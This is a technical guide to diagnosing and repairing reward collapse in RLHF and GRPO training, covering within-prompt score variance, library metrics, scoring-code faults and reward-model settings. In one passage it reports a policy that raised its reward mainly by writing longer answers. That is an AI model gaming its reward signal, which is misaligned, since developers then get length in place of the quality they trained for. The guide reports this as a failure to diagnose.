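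GRPO's division also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. When the penalty is a separate term in the loss, dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect on this balance as multiplying $\lambda$ by that standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.0071, a coefficient of 0.05 acts like 0.00035, so scoring noise can move the policy far from the reference model. If the implementation subtracts the penalty from each reward first, outputs with tied scores no longer have tied rewards. Their rewards differ only because of the penalty, and GRPO scales those differences to a standard deviation of 1.

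*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested what happens when all answers to a problem get the same reward. It sampled 512 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and kept 190 problems whose answers were either all correct or all wrong. It then compared GRPO training on these problems with GRPO training on ordinary MATH, using eight answers per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.001. On the 190 problems, the advantage signal vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. The paper concludes that such problems mainly keep the policy from changing and don't build ability, and it leaves them out of its later experiments.

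The result fits the arithmetic, with two qualifications. The paper tracked the average advantage, which is zero in any GRPO group when each output counts equally, so the average absolute advantage would have been more informative. And 512 failures don't prove that success is impossible. With a true success rate of 0.5%, all 512 attempts would fail about 8% of the time, and about 4% of groups of eight would contain a correct answer. When a learned reward model gives nearly tied scores, RLOO produces a small reward gradient alongside the penalty, while GRPO produces a full-sized reward gradient of uncertain quality.

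## How to find out why the scores are so close

When scores are too close together, the problem may be in the reward model, the policy, the prompts or the scoring code, and each needs a different fix. The checks below start with numbers the training library already logs and end with someone reading the outputs. Most of them use the same set of about 200 training prompts, with eight outputs per prompt from the starting policy, eight from the current one, and the reward model's score for every output.

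### Confirming the symptom

The signs of reward collapse are a flat mean reward, a policy that stays close to its starting point, and a small standard deviation of reward within each prompt. The mean reward is best measured on the fixed set of prompts, because the mean in the training log also changes when one batch has easier prompts than the next.

Each sign has other possible causes. If the outputs are identical to those from before training, the weights may never have changed. In *PPO Training does not improve SFT model outputs*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a developer reports identical metrics before and after PPO. Another user replies that even a failed run should change the outputs somewhat, and suspects that the program isn't writing the new weights. Comparing a few weight matrices from before and after training shows whether they changed. If the mean reward is flat but the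 policy has moved a long way, the updates are large but have no useful direction, which can happen when GRPO magnifies scoring noise. If scores within each prompt are well spread, the problem is more likely to be the learning rate, the KL penalty or too few updates.

The training log may omit the KL divergence from the starting policy. According to *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for GRPO in Hugging Face's open-source library TRL, the KL coefficient is zero by default and TRL logs `kl` only when it is nonzero. With the default setting, developers have to compute the divergence themselves from the current and starting policies' log-probabilities on the sampled outputs.

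A reported GRPO loss near zero is not evidence of collapse. Suppose the algorithm makes one update per batch and gives each of the $G$ outputs in a group equal weight. The loss it reports is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL} = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. The gradient multiplies each advantage by a different vector, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, so it generally doesn't cancel. A healthy run and a collapsed one can therefore report the same loss.

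*Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a forum thread from 2025, describes a developer's log that showed a loss of 0.0 throughout training, although the gradient norm was between 0.06 and 0.13. Someone replied by multiplying the final KL divergence of 0.00055 by the default coefficient of 0.04, which gave 0.000022, almost exactly the average loss the program printed at the end. The log probably rounded such small losses to 0.0.

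The reply concluded that the model was definitely training. Its weights were changing, but there is no sign of improvement in the log. The mean reward was 1.72 over the first ten log entries and 1.71 over the last ten, although the entries vary too much to rule out a gain of less than about 0.1. The KL divergence never rose above 0.0007. This run had the first two signs of reward collapse but not the third, since its `reward_std`, which in that version of TRL was the average standard deviation within groups, stayed between 0.52 and 0.79. Too little training is the likelier explanation, because the run made only about 240 updates, each on roughly four prompts, and changed only a small set of added weights.

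Newer versions of TRL count every token equally, so longer outputs have more influence on the reported loss. If a 100-token output has an advantage of +1 and a 300-token output has −1, the loss is 0.5 because the outputs differ in length, whether or not the policy is improving.

### Splitting the spread into two parts

The standard deviation that many libraries log covers every score in the batch, so it mixes differences between prompts with differences between outputs for the same prompt. The law of total variance separates them:

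$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}[r \mid x]\big]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big]}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

The policy learns which output is better from the within-prompt part. The following scores are invented.

| Prompt | Scores of four outputs | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news story | 3.03, 3.01, 2.99, 2.97 | 3.00 | 0.00050 | 0.022 |
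| Fix a short Python function | 0.52, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.00025 | 0.016 |
| Write a limerick about rain | −1.96, −1.99, −2.01, −2.04 | −2.00 | 0.00085 | 0.029 |

The within-prompt part is the average of the three variances, about 0.00053. The between-prompt part is the variance of the three means, about 4.17. Differences between outputs for the same prompt therefore account for roughly one part in 7,800 of the total variance. The standard deviation of all twelve scores is 2.04, which looks normal on a chart.

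A small within-prompt share shows that the batch figure is misleading, but it doesn't prove collapse alone, because each prompt's offset is arbitrary. Converting the score gaps into preference probabilities is more informative. The best and worst limericks differ by 0.08, which implies a 52% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one. If readers clearly prefer one of them, the scores are too close.

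The average variance of scores within a prompt can be high even when most prompts are nearly flat, so it helps to check the distribution over prompts too. If 5% of prompts have a variance of 2.5 and the rest have 0.00025, the average variance is about 0.125, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.35, but the median variance is only 0.00025. Eight outputs give only a rough estimate of a single prompt's variance, with a standard error of more than 50% of the variance if the scores are roughly normal, so individual prompts need more samples before being labeled flat.

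### What the training libraries log

An older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defined `reward_std` as the average standard deviation within groups, but TRL now computes it over the whole batch. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* would log 2.13 for the twelve scores above (it estimates the variance by dividing by 11, not 12). Two runs on different versions of TRL can therefore have very different values of `reward_std` for the same rewards.

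TRL also logs `frac_reward_zero_std`, the fraction of outputs whose group has a standard deviation of zero. The code allows only a tiny tolerance, so the metric would be 0 for the table above. If the developer sets `scale_rewards="batch"`, which divides advantages by the batch's standard deviation, the code tests that standard deviation instead of each group's. The metric then stays at 0 unless every output in the batch has the same score, even if the scores within most groups are identical. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documents the same two metrics for RLOO.

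verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), written for GRPO training of diffusion models, which generate images from noise, defines a more useful pair. `std_mean` averages the groups' standard deviations, and `zero_std_ratio` gives the share of groups with no spread. According to verl-omni, a decline in `std_mean` usually appears before `zero_std_ratio` jumps. Another common metric is `critic/advantages/std`, which walkinglabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary* lists among the statistics to watch. After GRPO's division by the standard deviation, however, it stays near 1 for groups with close scores.

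| Metric | What it measures | Does it reveal close scores that aren't exact ties? |
|---|---|---|
| `reward_std` (current TRL) | Spread of all rewards in the batch | No, because it mixes prompts |
| `frac_reward_zero_std` (TRL) | Share of outputs in groups with no spread | No |
| `std_mean` (verl-omni) | Average spread within groups | Yes, if compared with a known margin |
| `zero_std_ratio` (verl-omni) | Share of groups with no spread | No |
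| `critic/advantages/std` | Spread of the advantages | Not after division by each group's standard deviation |

TRL users can calculate the within-prompt figures from saved data. The `log_completions` option stores the prompts, outputs, rewards and advantages, which a short script can group by prompt. Calculating the figures inside a custom reward function is riskier, because TRL may spread one prompt's outputs over several processors, so each call may receive only part of a group.

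### Scoring deliberate contrasts

When the policy's outputs get similar scores, the reward model is giving similar scores either to everything or only to the kind of text this policy writes. You can find out which by having it score pairs of answers where one is known to be better.

- Preferred and rejected outputs from preference data that the reward model did not train on.
- A good answer and the same answer with its words shuffled. Keep the final punctuation and any end token in place so that the two texts end alike.
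- A good answer and a fluent answer to some other prompt.

Both answers in each pair need to be scored under the same prompt, because each prompt shifts the scores by an arbitrary offset. If the prompts differed, the gap between the scores would include the difference between their offsets. The table gives invented median gaps for three reward models. The last row uses absolute differences because nobody has yet judged which of the policy's outputs is better.

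| Comparison | Flat everywhere | Flat only on the policy's outputs | Ignores the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred minus rejected, held-out data | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Good answer minus shuffled version | 0.03 | 6.20 | 5.10 |
| Good answer minus answer to another prompt | 0.01 | 4.80 | 0.05 |
| Two outputs from the policy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

A reward model that gives nearly the same score to every output it scores either learned almost nothing or has a fault in its scoring code. If the scores are close only on the policy's outputs, the model and code basically work. Either the outputs are about equally good, or the reward model doesn't detect the differences between them. A reward model that ignores the prompt can still give a wide range of scores, but it may reward a polished answer to the wrong question. In that case, it's best to check whether the code cuts off the prompt before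 blaming the training data.

Shuffled text is easy to tell from normal text, so a large score gap between the two shows only that the reward model responds to gross incoherence. Held-out pairs can also be too easy. Preference datasets often pair answers from different language models, which may differ in length, formatting and general ability, whereas two samples from one policy share most of these features. Pairs in which the same model wrote both answers are a fairer test.

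### Reading the reward model's training log

If even the held-out pairs get close scores, the reward model's training log usually shows when the problem began. Equal scores give a Bradley–Terry loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, so the loss stays near that value if the model can't separate the outputs. Its accuracy should be near 50%, because tiny random differences put about half the pairs in the right order. With exact ties, accuracy can fall to 0% if the code counts a pair as correct only when the preferred output scores strictly higher.

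A loss near 0.693 with accuracy well above 50% means something else. If every margin has size $m$ and the model orders a share $p$ of pairs correctly, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(m,p) = \ln\!\big(1+e^{-m}\big) + (1-p)\,m$$

With 70% accuracy and margins of 0.04, the loss is 0.685. The lowest possible loss at that accuracy is 0.611, which requires margins of about 0.85. The reward model has learned much of the ranking, but its margins are about 21 times too small.

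You can test whether the scores are close only because of their scale by multiplying all the held-out margins by the constant that minimises the loss. A reply in *Reward Model reward value range*, another Hugging Face forum thread, recommends an equivalent calibration that divides the scores by a fitted temperature. You then multiply the scores of the policy's outputs by the same constant. If the gaps between those scores become reasonable too, rescaling the reward is enough. If they remain tiny beside the held-out margins, the reward model isn't separating the policy's outputs.

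Flat scores can't produce a held-out loss well above 0.693. At 70% accuracy, margins of 3 give a loss of 0.95, because the model ranks 30% of pairs wrongly by a wide margin. The average margin can hide this, since large positive and negative margins cancel, so it helps to plot the absolute margins as well. But some developers add a penalty to the loss that keeps scores centred on zero, or require a minimum margin, and equal scores can then give a loss above 0.693.

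### Ruling out faults in the scoring code

A reward model can pass its own evaluation and still give useless scores during reinforcement learning, because the evaluation program and the reinforcement learning program may prepare text differently. Running the same prompt and output through both programs and comparing the token IDs and scores immediately reveals most of the following faults.

**The score may come from the wrong token.** Programs process texts in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The scalar head should read the hidden state at the last real token. According to comments in TRL's code, the reward model's padding ID must match that of the tokeniser, the program that turns text into token IDs. With the wrong ID, the model doesn't recognise the padding and reads the score from a padding token. You can test for this by scoring an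 output alone and then in a batch with a much longer one. The two scores should agree, apart from slight rounding differences.

It also matters which side the padding is on. The example code in Lambert's *Reward Modeling* counts the real tokens and uses the count to find the last one, which works only when padding comes after the text. Suppose a 60-token prompt has four outputs of 40 tokens each, and another program adds 50 padding tokens before each text. Lambert's code would then read the fiftieth real token, which is still inside the prompt. The hidden state there depends only on the tokens up to that point, so all four outputs would get the same score whatever they contained.

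**Missing end tokens and chat templates.** Many reward models read the score from the token that marks the end of a text. An output that reaches the length limit has no such token, so the head reads whatever token comes last. TRL logs the share of these outputs as `completions/clipped_ratio`. Code can also miss an end token that is present if the same token is used for padding. EasyDeL's *Reward Model Training*, a guide to another training library, uses the end token for padding when the tokeniser has no padding token, and so does TRL. Code that identifies padding by token ID then skips the end token and reads the one before it. This does no harm if the reward model was trained that way, but Lambert's code would read the end token itself, so the same weights can give different scores there.

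A chat template adds markers showing where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. If the reward model was trained on text with those markers and now receives plain text, every input differs from its training data, and its scores may be a poor measure of quality.

**Truncation.** If the tokeniser keeps only the first 512 tokens of each text and the prompt uses 500 of them, the reward model receives only 12 tokens of each answer. If the prompt is longer than 512 tokens, the answers are cut off entirely and their scores tie exactly. In reward-model training, a pair of answers tied this way contributes a loss of 0.693 and no gradient. Decoding the token IDs back into text shows what was cut.

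One possible cause is an **untrained scalar head**. TRL accepts a model's name as a reward function and loads that model with a one-output head. If the saved model has no trained head, the Transformers library fills in random values and prints a warning that is easy to miss in a long log. Training then proceeds on arbitrary scores. One way to check is to load the reward model twice with different random seeds and score the same outputs each time. If the head is random, the scores will change.

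The reward model can also return the wrong number of scores. It should return one, but Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* explains that the software class most developers use for reward models was built for classification and returns one score per category. In *Training RewardTrainer*, a developer noticed that a library example left GPT-2 at its default of two scores. Code that expects one reward may then use the wrong score or average the two.

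**Rounding.** Developers often run reward models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory but keeps only about two or three significant digits. EasyDeL's example loads its reward model this way. The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grows with their size: about 0.004 between 0.5 and 1, 0.03125 between 4 and 8, and 0.125 between 16 and 32.

The scores for the Python function in the earlier table, 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, remain distinct after rounding. Adding 4.5 to each doesn't change the preferences, but the scores then round to 5.03125, 5, 5 and 4.96875. Adding 19.5 instead makes all four round to 20. A reward model whose scores have drifted far from zero can therefore lose real differences between outputs.

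You can check by scoring the outputs again with the reward model running in 32-bit precision and counting the distinct values in each group. Converting existing bfloat16 scores to 32 bits won't restore the lost digits. TRL's `cast_lm_head_to_fp32` setting runs the policy's output layer in 32-bit precision but doesn't change the reward model.

The reply in *Reward Model reward value range* suggests a centring penalty for reward models whose outputs look constant. Centring would help if a large offset makes different scores round to the same value, but it can't separate outputs that the reward model scores alike for any other reason.

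Numerical error can also create differences that aren't real. Interconnects reports that avoiding 16-bit precision reduced but didn't eliminate discrepancies in models with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order. Rescoring the same outputs in differently arranged batches measures the error in a particular setup. If a score typically moves by 0.02 and the within-prompt standard deviation is 0.016, the spread may be entirely noise.

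### Reading the outputs

If the code is sound, take the 20 prompts with the smallest spread and read all the outputs for each. Four patterns are common.

If the answers are near-duplicates, that suggests the problem is in the policy. TRL's `entropy` metric, which measures how uncertain the policy is about each next token, will often be low as well. You can check this by scoring a different language model's answers to the same prompts. If those scores are well spread, the reward model can distinguish answers when they differ.

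Sometimes the outputs differ in wording but are equally good, as with several correct replies to a simple factual question, so their scores should be close.

The scores may also all be at the top or bottom of the scale, which is common when a verifier gives 0 or 1 or a language model gives marks out of ten. verl-omni treats a `zero_std_ratio` that stays above 0.5 as a sign of saturated rewards or badly matched task difficulty. It helps to check the individual marks before accepting that explanation. When a reward adds up points for separate criteria, two answers can meet different criteria and still receive the same total, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*.

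The remaining pattern is a group of outputs that differ obviously in quality but barely in score. Two people can check for this by independently choosing the better output in about 100 pairs from the current policy. If they agree only about half the time, the outputs are probably equal in quality. If they agree on 85 pairs and the reward model matches their choice in only 45 of those, it isn't detecting the differences they judge by. If it matches their choice in 75, it ranks the outputs mostly correctly, but the gaps between its scores are too small. With 85 pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so detecting small differences between reward models will take more pairs.

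### From finding to repair

| Finding | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs are identical before and after training | The program never updated or saved the weights | Fix the training or loading code |
| Mean reward is flat, but scores within prompts are well spread | Updates too small or too few, or a strong KL penalty | Change the policy's training settings |
| One constant makes both held-out and policy margins reasonable | Small reward scale | Multiply the rewards or reduce the KL coefficient |
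| All contrasts are flat, with loss near 0.693 and accuracy near 50% | The reward model learned almost nothing, or its inputs are faulty | Check the code, then the learning rate, initialisation and model size |
| Held-out accuracy is good, but margins are uneven and often tiny | The data or loss did not teach the size of the differences | Change the preference data or ranking loss |
| Held-out pairs separate, but clearly different policy outputs do not | The reward model lacks comparisons like these | Train it on pairs from the current policy |
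| An answer to another prompt scores as well as the right one | The prompt is missing, or the reward model ignores it | Fix the template or truncation, then add such pairs to the training data |
| Scores change with the other texts in the batch | Padding fault or numerical error | Correct the padding and use higher precision |
| Ties disappear in 32-bit precision | Rounding | Run the reward model in 32-bit precision and centre its scores |
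| Outputs are near-duplicates | Narrow policy | Use a more varied starting policy or change the sampling |
| Outputs differ but are equally good | Nothing to learn from the prompt | Remove the prompt or sample it less often |
| All outputs get the top or bottom mark | Coarse scale, or prompts too easy or too hard | Use a finer scale or prompts of different difficulty |
| Answers meet different criteria but get the same total | The sum hides the differences | Change how the reward combines the criteria |

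## Repairing the reward model by capacity, initialisation and learning rate

When a reward model gives close scores even to pairs with an obvious winner, and the scoring code is sound, the usual suggestions are a larger model, better starting weights or a tuned learning rate. These are standard remedies for any neural network that learns too little. OpenAI discussed all three for reward models in an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. It was concerned there with stable training, computing cost and validation loss, and did not mention close scores. None of the studies below tests the three remedies together against near-identical scores, so the case for each rests on how the loss works and on experiments with other aims.

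### The loss pushes equal scores apart

For a pair with margin $m$, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = -\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is close to −1 for a badly misranked pair and close to 0 for a pair the model already ranks with confidence. At equal scores it is −1/2, half its maximum magnitude. A reward model therefore can't settle at a margin of zero unless annotators split evenly over similar pairs, so that the gradients cancel. If the model still scores both responses alike on pairs with clear labels, the cause must lie in how the margin responds to the model's weights.

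The scalar head multiplies the last hidden state $h$ by a weight vector $w$ and adds a bias, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With $\Delta h = h^+ - h^-$,

$$m = w \cdot \Delta h = \|w\|\,\|\Delta h\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A margin can be small because the head's weights are small, because the two hidden states are close, or because the head points in the wrong direction. The gradients for the head and for the backbone, the language model underneath it, are

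$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\sigma(-m)\,\Delta h, \qquad \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = -\sigma(-m)\,(J^+ - J^-)^\top w$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the backbone's weights, and $J^+$ and $J^-$ contain the derivatives of the two hidden states with respect to those weights.

The head's gradient is proportional to the difference $\Delta h$ between the pair's hidden states. One plain gradient step on the head, with learning rate $\eta$, raises the pair's margin $m$ by $\eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\|\Delta h\|^2$. If the two hidden states are ten times closer together, the gradient is a tenth as large and the margin grows a hundredth as much. The same step changes the margin of another pair, with difference $\Delta h'$, by $\eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta h \cdot \Delta h'$, so the head learns a general preference only when the differences in many pairs point roughly the same way.

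Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, measured this effect on real preference data. They grouped pairs with nearly the same margin, so that the loss had nearly the same slope for each, and found that gradients within a group still grew with the distance between a pair's hidden states. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the Reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the weakest gradients. One example is a Go function that should return the largest prime factor of a number that isn't prime. The rejected version calls `isPrime(n)` instead of `isPrime(j)`, so it always returns 1.

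The proportionality is exact for the head. For the backbone, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper limit, which assumes that texts with similar hidden states respond similarly to changes in the weights. Where this assumption fails, training can pull two nearly identical hidden states apart. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale gradients. Adam would rescale the batch's total gradient, but pairs with distant hidden states would still dominate it.

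Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by $\mu/(\|\Delta h\| + \epsilon)$, where $\mu$ is a running average of the distance $\|\Delta h\|$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. With gemma-2b-it, a small language model, and 80,000 training pairs, NormBT raised accuracy on Reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7%, while gradient clipping raised it to 78.0%. Normalising the hidden states before the head lowered it to 73.2%, because this adjusts their overall scale without moving close pairs apart. Over five random seeds with half the data, NormBT gained 5.2 ± 2.1 points on Reasoning. These accuracies don't show whether the margins grew. Xie and colleagues warn that NormBT may amplify noise when a dataset contains many near-duplicate answers.

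### Four ways for scores to stay flat

For a rough estimate of how distance and learning rate combine, suppose the hidden state has 4,096 entries, each about 1 in size, and the head starts with random weights whose standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{4097}$. Adam moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per update. On a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rate averages half its peak, so a peak of $10^{-5}$ lets each weight move by about 0.005 over 1,000 updates. The table assumes that the difference between two hidden states is spread evenly over the entries and that every update moves a given weight in the same direction.

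| Distance between hidden states, relative to their length | Typical margin before training | Most the head can add at a peak rate of $10^{-7}$ | Most the head can add at a peak rate of $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

When the hidden states are similar (bottom row), even at the higher learning rate the head can add only 0.02 to the margin, which corresponds to a 50.5% chance that a judge prefers the better answer.

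Developers sometimes freeze the backbone to save memory and train only the head. The table then shows the most that training can achieve. This limit doesn't apply if they also train the backbone, because the hidden states can then move apart.

The learning rate in the third column, $10^{-7}$, is too small. Training the head barely changes the margin, even for answers whose hidden states are well separated, and the backbone's weights hardly move.

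A learning rate that is far too high can also flatten the scores. Large early updates may overwrite what the backbone learned in pretraining. If the backbone then produces almost the same hidden state for every text, $\Delta h$ is close to zero and the head's gradient vanishes. Lowering the learning rate at that point may not rescue the run, so restarting from the original weights is safer.

Logging the median of $\|\Delta h\|/\|h\|$ on held-out pairs, before and during training, helps to tell these cases apart.

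| Cause | Relative distance between hidden states | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar hidden states | Tiny from the start, and grows little | The loss falls on easy pairs only |
| Frozen backbone | Exactly constant | Only the head's weights change |
| Learning rate too small | Almost constant | The loss is still falling slowly when training ends |
| Learning rate destructively large | Normal at first, then close to zero | The loss often spikes before it goes flat |

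Another quick test is to train the reward model repeatedly on 32 pairs, each with an obvious winner. A model with several billion parameters should memorise them and bring the loss below 0.1, which takes margins of about 2.2. If it can't, the developer should look for a code fault, a frozen backbone or a bad learning rate before trying a larger model. Passing the test shows that the optimisation works, but not that the model will separate new pairs.

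### Capacity

A larger reward model can help when a smaller one produces nearly the same hidden state for answers that people can tell apart, such as a correct proof and a copy with one wrong step. It can't recover text that the tokeniser cut off or learn a preference that is missing from the training data.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's early RLHF work on summarising Reddit posts. It trained reward models of three sizes on the same data, with four random seeds for each size. The last column gives the share of pairs on which the reward model agreed with GPT-3.5.

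| Reward model size | Validation accuracy | Standard deviation of all validation scores | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | 1.66 | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 1.36 | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 1.91 | 76.7% |

Accuracy in ranking pairs rises with each increase in model size, but the middle model's scores are less spread out than the smallest model's. The standard deviation also pools scores from all prompts, so it doesn't measure reward variance.

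In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) measured how reward model size affects the trained policy. They trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the policy's average score on five benchmarks, four for reasoning and one for general knowledge. The SFT model scored 50.7.

| Algorithm and outputs per prompt | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
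|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 outputs | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, 4 outputs | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO, 16 outputs | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 16 outputs | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model added 0.6 to 1.6 points. Sampling 16 outputs per prompt with the smaller reward model produced a good part of that gain. On AlignBench, which tests general alignment with people's preferences and so is closer to ordinary RLHF, the smaller reward model gave clearly better results. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference labels.

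These results can't show whether a larger reward model spreads its scores more widely. Hou and colleagues applied GRPO's normalisation to each prompt's rewards even when they used PPO, so a reward model with tiny gaps between its scores would have had the same overall influence as one with large gaps. The 32-billion-parameter model's advantage on reasoning must therefore have come from which answers it scored higher and from the relative sizes of the gaps.

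More recently, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reasoning models in several stages, one of them RLHF. Policies trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model scored around 3% higher on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, than policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter one. On coding benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers. This is a different fault from reward collapse, because the scores still varied enough to train the policy, but they rewarded length. *Nemotron-Cascade* also found that a reward model with a higher score on RewardBench didn't always produce a better policy.

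For the older InstructGPT work, OpenAI chose a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for PPO's value function. They would also have needed far more computation. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong policies.

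These comparisons report how size affects accuracy, benchmark scores or stability. Only *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* gives a figure for spread, a pooled standard deviation. Better accuracy may not bring a wider spread, since Razin and colleagues showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can still have low reward variance.

A developer who suspects that a reward model lacks capacity can run a quick test before training a larger one. The developer runs a few hundred human-labeled pairs of policy outputs through the small and the large language model, without training either, and records the difference between the final hidden states for each pair. The developer then fits a strongly regularised linear classifier to each model's differences and tests it on held-out pairs. If the classifier picks the preferred output 70% of the time for the large model and only 52% for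 the small one, a larger reward model is worth trying. If both results stay near 50%, a larger model is less likely to help, though full training can bring out features that a linear classifier misses.

### Initialisation of the backbone

Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, an SFT or instruction-tuned model, or a reward model trained on other data.

OpenAI got similar results when it started the reward model from plain GPT-3, from the SFT model, or from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model finetuned on public language tasks such as question answering. The final version started from the finetuned 6-billion-parameter model, "mostly for historical reasons", according to the appendix of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, although the main text describes a reward model that started from the SFT model.

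In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared reward models initialised from LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model, and Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B finetuned on 52,000 instructions with answers from a GPT-3 model. They expected instruction tuning to help, but with all other settings equal, the reward model that started from Alpaca was less accurate on every test set, most clearly when both were trained on all the general preference data. They suggest that Alpaca had overfitted to GPT-3's answers. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and Alpaca is an early and narrow example of instruction tuning, so the result is stronger evidence against starting from an overfitted SFT model than for always starting from a pretrained one.

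The starting model can also affect how sensitive training is to its settings. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) trained reward models on answers accompanied by written criticism from other language models. Runs that started from LLaMA2-7B-Base were sensitive to the training settings, which the paper attributes to the model being fairly small and not instruction-tuned. The paper used one peak learning rate for its two larger starting models, Command R and Command 35B-Base. Judging by its name, Command 35B-Base was not instruction-tuned either, so size is the likelier explanation.

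The head of an existing reward model already points in a useful direction, so its margins don't have to grow from random values. Cheng and colleagues trained a general reward model on fewer than 200,000 comparisons, then continued training it at the same learning rate on preferences specific to fields such as business or literature. It makes sense to score the policy's outputs with the existing reward model before training it further. If it separates answers that people tell apart, it may need little or no further training. If it scores them alike, the new reward model will too, unless the new data corrects this.

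Better starting weights can repair a reward model whose backbone has lost useful distinctions between outputs or never had them. They won't help if the scoring program is faulty or the policy's outputs really are equally good.

### The head's first weights and the normalisation of scores

OpenAI's early RLHF code drew the head's first weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

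$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d+1}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* confirmed this from the code and points out a slip in the formula that OpenAI's paper printed. If each entry is about 1 in size, the random score of a text then has a standard deviation of about 1, however wide the model is. With a fixed standard deviation for the weights, wider models would start with more widely scattered scores.

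The example code in Lambert uses PyTorch's default initialisation, which draws weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$. Their standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{3d}$, so the first scores spread about 0.58 times as widely as they would with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, but the difference hardly matters after training.

Even a head that starts at exactly zero recovers quickly. All scores tie at first, but the head's gradient for a pair is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta h$, as large as for any other tie. The backbone's gradient contains the head's weights $w$ as a factor, so the backbone doesn't change in the first update and starts to learn once the head's weights are no longer zero. Small initial weights are therefore unlikely to explain scores that are still flat after a full epoch. Weights that start much too large produce large random margins, which push the initial loss well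 above 0.693 and have to be undone early in training.

After training, OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* did this by scoring every reference summary and setting the head's bias to cancel the average. Without this shift, the average score is arbitrary. Across four seeds of the paper's 2.8-billion-parameter reward model, the mean validation score had a standard deviation of 2.4, while accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points.

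The shift doesn't affect any prompt's reward variance, apart from reducing rounding error. Dividing by a standard deviation does change the gaps between rewards. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) normalised rewards with a running mean and variance from earlier batches and then clipped them. Like any rescaling, the normalisation only corrects rewards whose scale is too small, and the clipping can create ties. If the limit is 5, two outputs with normalised rewards of 6 and 9 both receive 5, and the policy can't learn which is better. Counting the rewards exactly at the limit shows whether this is happening.

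### Published learning rates and epochs

Published learning rates for reward models differ by a factor of 80. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how answer length influences RLHF, uses $10^{-5}$, as does *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), which is on training with plausible but wrong reasoning.

| Work | Year | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* | 2026 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 8 per GPU | 1 |
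| *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* | 2024 | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 32 | 1 |
| *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | 2024 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 64 | 1 |
| *A Long Way to Go* | 2023 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4 | 1–2 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2023 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 64 | 1 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 64 prompts, up to 2,304 comparisons | 1 |

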